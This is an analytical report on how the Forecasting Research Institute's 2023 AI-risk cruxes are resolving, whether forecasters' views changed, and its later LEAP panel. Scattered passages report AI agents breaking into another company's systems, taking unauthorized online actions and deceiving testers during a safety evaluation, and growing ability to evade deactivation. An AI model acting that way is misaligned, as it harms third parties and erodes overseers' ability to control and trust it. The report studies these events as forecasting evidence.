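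The 2023 wording avoids most of these complaints because it requires the same questions for both sides, fresh forecasts, and a team of humans. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results raised the opposite objection, that comparing one model with the median of many people is unfair to AI because medians are usually more accurate than individuals. The 2023 question uses that comparison, so an AI that only matched a typical superforecaster would fail.

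A Metaculus contest comes closer to these conditions than ForecastBench does. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answered the same forecasting questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the humans won by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. However, the combined bots are not quite "an AI system", and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

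An AI also won an open competition, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, in September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of people and bots took part, so the result is a good sign of progress, but it does not show that a chosen system would beat the median of ten superforecasters on 100 new questions.

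It is too early to settle the question, but a "yes" in 2030 now looks more likely than not. FRI plans a new round with superforecasters in fall 2026, which will replace the stale baseline with one that stays current for a while. The main ambiguity in FRI's wording is whether the human team may use AI. By 2030, banning it could be as artificial as denying forecasters a search engine.

A "yes" would not mean that AI could replace the participants in an exercise like this one, because the exercise required conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on those when FRI tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

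### Mathematics, code and signs of dangerous goals

For a "yes", the mathematics question requires AI to be "responsible for" a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. FRI defined "responsible" generously, to mean that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system, so the answer could be "yes" even if a mathematician did much of the work.

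OpenAI has made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium problems. In October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. They include a result related to the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, for one class of mathematical objects. Neither result solves the full problem. OpenAI warned that the results it had not put into a form that computers can check might contain errors.

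If the Navier–Stokes claim covers the prize problem and mathematicians accept it, the question's criterion is met. People may argue about the proof for a while, but they share a standard for judging it. Unlike a dispute over a vague word, this one should end with more checking.

The coding question is much harder to settle. It resolves "yes" if AI can "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" before 2030. AI certainly writes a lot of code now. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, but that figure doesn't measure bugs. Human programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug, so a strict judge could refuse to answer "yes" however good AI became, while a lenient one could answer "yes" today. The question uses further details from Metaculus, which might narrow that range, but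 it still needs a success rate for "reliably" and a test for "bug-free".

For the question about instrumental goals, FRI required at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models "in different domains independently demonstrating convergent instrumental subgoals". The July attack looks like an example, since the agents broke into another company's systems as a means to some other end. But an investigation by METR is not peer review, and it would cover only one domain. RepliBench doesn't help either, because it measures what models can do when told to. "Independently" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the models acted without instructions, or that four separate groups of researchers found the effect.

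A related question is whether there is a significant example of power-seeking from a leading model, defined as a demonstrated capability for "sustained deception of human experts". Power-seeking and deception are different, since an agent can seize resources openly or deceive people without gaining any power. In August 2026 Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported that a UK evaluation had caught agents based on both companies' models taking unauthorized actions online. Readers who care mainly about power-seeking will count this, but those who apply the definition closely will want to know which experts the agents deceived and for how long.

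### Policy, investment and disasters

None of the conditions in the policy questions has been met. On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's report *'Robust Internal Control'*. It therefore doesn't satisfy FRI's question, which requires regulation. The question doesn't specify which AI systems the regulation must cover, so a federal rule about testing AI in a narrow field, such as medical devices, could arguably satisfy it without affecting the most advanced models.

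The requirements for a US–China safety body are far stricter. It must be an intergovernmental organization with a budget of at least $20 million that promotes AI standards and verifies that its members follow them. Leaders of alignment organizations must also agree that the people running it understand existential risk from AI. In September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This does not meet the requirements, because a dialogue has no members whose compliance could be verified. OpenAI's pauses also do not count as an enforced international pause of six months, because one company chose them and could end them.

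One agreed indicator is a fall in AI investment to 25% of its 2021 level by 2030, as measured in a named dataset. Spending has risen instead. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. FRI chose a different measure, but a fall on that scale would require a historic crash.

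Either deaths or financial damage can settle the disaster questions. For "escalating warning shots", the first event must kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second must follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage. Two sufficiently damaging cyberattacks could therefore produce a "yes" without killing anyone. No AI incident is known to have come near either threshold.

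FRI had to clarify this question twice while participants were working on it. It excluded falls in a company's market value, and it excluded AI drones in the war in Ukraine because similar violence could have happened without AI. It included a terrorist who uses AI to build a much more dangerous biological weapon than they could have built without it. These clarifications rule out some of the easiest ways to claim a "yes". Causation is still difficult to establish, since more than 80% of a panel must agree that the event would not have passed the threshold without AI developments after 2022.

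### Who decides, and by what date

The questions least open to argument use data that outsiders will publish anyway, such as Gallup polls, the makeup of the S&P 500 or the World Bank's figure for world output. Neither side can claim a result early on these questions. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes, so some of the clearest questions have little bearing on what the two sides disagree about. The 2030 survey of superforecasters is an exception, because it has a clear threshold of 5% and was the skeptics' most valuable question.

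Most of the questions about dangerous behavior need a judge, and FRI assigned different judges to different questions. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the exercise, would decide who deserves credit for a mathematical proof and which projects count as similar to METR. The concerned group alone would choose the panel that decides whether alignment has been solved. A skeptic has reason to distrust some of these arrangements, but a panel chosen by the concerned group would be especially credible if it announced that alignment was solved.

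The hour-long question on US regulation has the fairest arrangement for handling an ambiguous resolution. Experienced forecasters will settle it, half of them recommended by each camp. FRI also made the standard stricter when it revised the question. The ten-minute version required that policies "are being implemented", which could describe a bill far from becoming law. The revised version requires credible evidence that the federal government has formally implemented them.

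The deadlines also differ. The hour-long questions on replication and regulation run to December 31, 2030, while those on robotics, coding and war end at the start of 2030. Many others say only "by 2030", which could mean either date, and the text of the shutdown question has no date. METR expects AI's ability to evade deactivation to improve substantially within months, so a year's difference, which may have seemed minor in 2023, could decide the answer to a question about an ability like this.

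## Whether views moved when indicators resolved

To check how well the 2023 participants predicted their own reactions, someone has to ask them the ultimate question again after a crux resolves and compare their new answers with their conditional forecasts. Yael, the concerned participant in the earlier example, started at 22.9%. She expected to be at 30.5% after a "yes" on the autonomous replication question, and her answers implied 19.4% after a "no". If the answer is "no" and she says 19% in January 2031, she predicted her reaction well. An answer of 35% would mean either that she predicted it badly or that something else changed her mind.

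### What a fair test would need

A conditional forecast is an average over every world in which the crux turns out a certain way. Yael's 19.4% covers a 2031 in which AI research has stalled, and also one in which AI runs most large companies but nobody ever tested it for replication. She could reasonably be well below 19.4% in one of those worlds and well above it in the other without her original figure being wrong. Only the average over many such cases should match the original forecasts. Even with 22 people, that average would be hard to interpret, because they all live through the same seven years, and a single war or alignment breakthrough could move all their views in the same direction.

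Comparing participants with each other would remove some of this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute keeps the 2023 forecasts in a public repository, and its documentation gives the example of Eve, a skeptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance that a question about severe cyberattacks would resolve "yes", and said her 3% forecast would not change if it did. Another participant at 3% might have expected such attacks to double their forecast. If the attacks happen and both participants move to 5%, their conditional forecasts did not help predict who would react. If only the other participant's forecast rises, the conditional forecasts were informative, regardless of other news that year.

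The test would work much better on the concerned participants than on the skeptics. Blake, the skeptic paired with Yael, expected to stay very close to 0.2% however the replication question resolved, and someone who rounds to 0.2% will give the same forecast in every case. For people like Blake, a follow-up could detect only a change they had not expected, such as a jump to 2%.

FRI can only ask its questions in 2030 if there has been no catastrophe by then, and surviving that long should itself lower forecasts slightly. Suppose someone puts the risk by 2100 at 20%, including 2 percentage points before 2030. If there is no catastrophe by 2030, their forecast should average about 18.4% (18 ÷ 98). A modest drop therefore doesn't have to mean that any crux resolved reassuringly.

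FRI does not appear to have followed up with the 22 participants. The 2025 journal article covers the same eight weeks, so the group's only recorded changes in view date from spring 2023, before any crux could resolve. Outsiders can use the repository to calculate what view each participant should hold after a given event, but the data are anonymized, so only FRI could ask the participants what they now think.

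There has also been little to ask participants about so far. The one question that has apparently resolved "yes", on developers disabling a power-seeking AI system, would be an awkward first test because skeptics who think OpenAI's pauses don't count would have no reason to update. A follow-up would have to ask participants whether they accept the resolution before asking for a new forecast.

### The 2022 forecasts, scored

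The nearest evidence comes from the tournament that preceded the exercise. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects including nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of its 2025 accuracy review, reports that both groups had expected slower AI progress than occurred, and that the superforecasters were further off.

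| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
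| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Someone with no prior opinion about which group understood AI progress better should now lean toward the experts. They gave the olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and gave the outcomes on the other three questions between two and three and a half times the probability. Multiplying all four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but the evidence is much weaker than that because the calculation assumes the four results are independent. All four largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected.

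The experts' advantage did not hold across the full set of questions. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts' better record on AI could therefore reflect general optimism about their own subject as much as special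 insight into it.

Neither group did especially well against simple forecasting rules. Individual forecasters beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin, but they did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat the trend rule.

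FRI had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views on long-term risk to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not reliably more or less worried than the rest. This result counts against the popular arguments that good forecasters recognize fears of AI as unfounded and that the people who understand AI best fear it most. Skill may still matter for judging long-term risk, because FRI measured accuracy on questions about hydrogen prices and weapons as well as AI, and the scores of the best and worst groups hardly differed.

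In its review, FRI scored the old forecasts but did not report asking for new ones, so it is unknown whether the superforecasters who gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance have since raised their estimates of extinction risk.

It isn't obvious that the skeptics' views should have moved. The skeptics in the 2023 exercise, most of them superforecasters from this tournament, gave several reasons for their low estimates. One was that 2100 is too soon, and anyone who relied on that reason should have become more worried when AI reached a milestone a decade before the superforecasters' median date. Another was that killing everyone is hard, and an olympiad medal doesn't change that. The tournament's organizers could have distinguished these two kinds of skeptic by asking in 2022, "What would your extinction forecast be if an AI won gold by 2025?" Without the answers, there is no way to tell whether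 a superforecaster whose forecast stayed the same ignored relevant evidence or correctly judged it irrelevant.

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. FRI plans to use the batch's results to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk.

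### A panel that answers the same questions again

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys designed to detect changes of mind among AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public (*Introducing LEAP*).

Repeated surveys usually sample different people each time. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. Researchers may have responded to real progress. They may also have been following an old habit, noted in earlier studies, of placing such AI 15 to 25 years in the future, since 2047 was 24 years away. Following the same individuals makes it easier to tell whether people changed their minds or the sample changed, and to see which people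 respond to which events.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated a question for the first time in spring 2026, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, not about when AGI will arrive, as the title might suggest. Panelists divided their probabilities among the levels of a scale devised by statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

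| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2025, superforecasters most often considered the credit card level likeliest. Nine months later, they most often chose the electricity level. This is the clearest case so far of the more skeptical group moving closer to the other as events unfolded, without any organized debate between them.

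Many individual answers changed more than the average did, in both directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some of that is probably noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answer when asked a hard question twice. The rise in the average is more reliable than any individual's change, but it is small. FRI had not asked panelists beforehand what would change their minds, so nobody can say whether the rise of 0.39 was too large, too small or about right.

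A higher level on Silver's scale doesn't mean higher risk, so a skeptic could come to rate AI much higher without becoming any more afraid of it. Agriculture and electricity scored high because they changed how people live, and someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could give it a 9. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

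FRI's report gives no earlier answers to the AGI question. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, expected this in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. FRI's definition requires the system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Because this definition is stricter than those in older surveys, comparing the dates can't show whose views changed.

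Answers are also hard to interpret because the question is about what other panelists will agree on, so each answer mixes a forecast about technology with a forecast about opinion. FRI had already revised its launch report after readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out an error involving this kind of question. Anyone comparing answers across years will need to check that the question's wording and the description of the results stayed the same.

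On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than the experts do. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expect it by 2030. In 2022, superforecasters gave a later date than experts for AI winning an olympiad gold medal. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and neither group has the same members as in the tournament, so this reversal doesn't show that individuals changed their minds. It does mean that superforecasters can't be assumed to be skeptics in 2026.

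For one of the new forecasts, FRI asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left, so the panel may well have underestimated AI progress again.

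### Risk forecasts with no earlier figures

In LEAP's next survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists forecast the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They gave forecasts for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the results.

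| Median expert's forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, with no scenario specified, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These figures reflect views in mid-2026, but FRI published no earlier answers to these questions from the same panel, so they can't yet show whether views changed. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% by 2100 on a similar question, but they were different people and FRI had recruited them differently.

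The scenario forecasts could be used to run the test that nobody has run on the 22 participants. By 2030 it should be fairly clear which scenario was closer to the truth. The panelists' own answers imply that the median expert should then forecast roughly 10% for 2100 if progress has been rapid and roughly 2% if it has been slow. A difference that large would be easy to detect, and the panel is many times bigger than the 2023 group. But the three-year panel began in summer 2025 and will end in 2028, so FRI would have to extend it or contact its members again.

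Panelists might agree about what happened and still disagree about the risk. Optimistic and pessimistic panelists both wrote that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about what happens next. Some expected early disasters to frighten governments into protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity, so a disaster in 2029 could reassure them once they saw the response. The same disaster would probably alarm panelists who doubt that governments would act.

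Two other questions could give FRI an earlier chance to ask again. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event occurs, both groups think there is a 25% chance it will come by 2031. The threshold of 50 deaths is far lower than the 10,000 in the 2023 question on escalating warning shots, so it is much more likely to produce a usable result.

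Panelists also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models were already public, so FRI ruled that this did not count and left the question open. Strict rulings are good for scoring forecasts but a poor guide to what people learned. A panelist who had doubted that governments would ever intervene might reasonably have changed their mind that day.

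In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard on which a group of leading language models forecasts the probability of catastrophes. FRI can request new forecasts at any time, so the dashboard may show within days how an event changes the estimates. That could help measure how much an event should change the views of someone who follows the news closely, but it can't show whether Blake's views have changed. A model's forecasts may also shift because its developer has updated it.

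### Forecasters who were already worried

The AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people made forecasts about AI in 2025, on questions that have since resolved. Epoch AI analyzed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, but did not report the accuracy of worried and unworried respondents separately. The respondents also leaned toward worry. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, and half expected such machines by 2030.

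It did compare people by timeline. Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference was well within the range of chance (p = 0.39). The 2022 tournament had a similar result, in that short-term accuracy did not show whose view of the longer run was better.

The survey is still a useful record of how one mostly worried group performed. Its median forecast for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a set of machine learning research problems, the median was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The group overestimated progress on one coding benchmark and underestimated it on cybersecurity, where it forecast 62% and AI reached 82%. Worry about catastrophe had evidently not led these people to consistently exaggerate technical progress. But they forecast only a year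 ahead, which is much easier than forecasting over the three years between the 2022 tournament and the olympiad. Their better results therefore don't show that they would have beaten the superforecasters.

The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. They were also too relaxed about one of the dangers, giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did.

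Epoch AI's analysis also helps explain why a dramatic benchmark result can leave both sides' views unchanged. Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AI to take decades longer, disagree about how much benchmarks reveal. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to do real work can expect rapid gains on all of them and still have long timelines, so those gains give them no reason to change their view. A benchmark is a good crux only for people who have said beforehand that their long-run view depends on it.

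### Statements without a baseline

Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported in September that Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous and permanent results. Christiano was already concerned about AI risk, so his statement doesn't show that skeptics and concerned experts are converging. It also includes no probability or indicator, so it can't be compared with a conditional forecast.

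In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor, of *AI as Normal Technology*, republished a 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They think today's estimates of existential risk are no more rigorous than those of 2024, because no validated model or method supports them. They fear that such numbers make vague intuitions look precise. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

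If they are right, measuring persuasion by changes in these forecasts is questionable. A skeptic who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% may have learned something or may have guessed slightly differently. A follow-up of the 2023 participants could answer part of this objection. If their forecasts changed by about as much as they had predicted, including not at all for those who predicted no change, the forecasts would at least reflect stable beliefs that respond to evidence, though those beliefs could still be wrong.

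### How it has gone in other sciences

In neuroscience, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on and registered their predictions before an experiment, and some predictions on both sides failed. A group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Integrated information theory links consciousness mainly to the back of the brain, and its supporters predicted that areas there would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw an image. Global neuronal workspace theory gives the front of the brain a central role, and its supporters predicted a burst of activity both when an image appeared and when it disappeared. The consortium reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it did not find the lasting synchronization and mostly did not find the second burst. Other predictions on both sides held up, and neither camp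 gave up its theory.

That may be less stubborn than it sounds. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another consciousness project, INTREPID, describes what happens when an experiment has to yield a prediction from every theory involved. A theory with few implications for the experiment needs extra assumptions to produce a prediction, and its supporters then hold that prediction with low confidence. The search for a test that applies to every theory can also lead to a compromise experiment on something peripheral to them. When a prediction that relied on extra assumptions fails, supporters can reasonably blame those assumptions.

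Cruxes about AI have the same weakness, because each participant needed a chain of assumptions to connect an event by 2030 with the risk by 2100. A concerned participant who sees no autonomous replication by 2030 can stay concerned by dropping the assumption that replication would come first. FRI's method has one advantage over the consciousness projects here, because the conditional forecasts show how strong each participant thought the connection was. A participant who changes their view only slightly is therefore not evading the result if they forecast a change that small.

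Isch and colleagues knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat. They suggest that the experiments may rarely produce a clear winner, that people who suspect their theory is weak may avoid taking part, or that participants may find ways to protect their views even under strict rules. One of the three arbiters they questioned had overseen several projects and had never seen anyone entirely change their mind. This arbiter thought the results had not called for it, since they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating. Kahneman did not expect people to change their minds much either.

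Even this evidence relies on participants' later accounts of whether they had changed their minds. Isch and colleagues did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after a project. They recommend that future researchers do so, and that they record each side's beliefs in detail before the study begins. One participant advised writing down "notes, predictions, beliefs, conditional beliefs". FRI has had the 2023 participants' conditional beliefs on file for more than three years, a record that most of the experimental projects lack, and it could ask them the ultimate question again without waiting for 2030.
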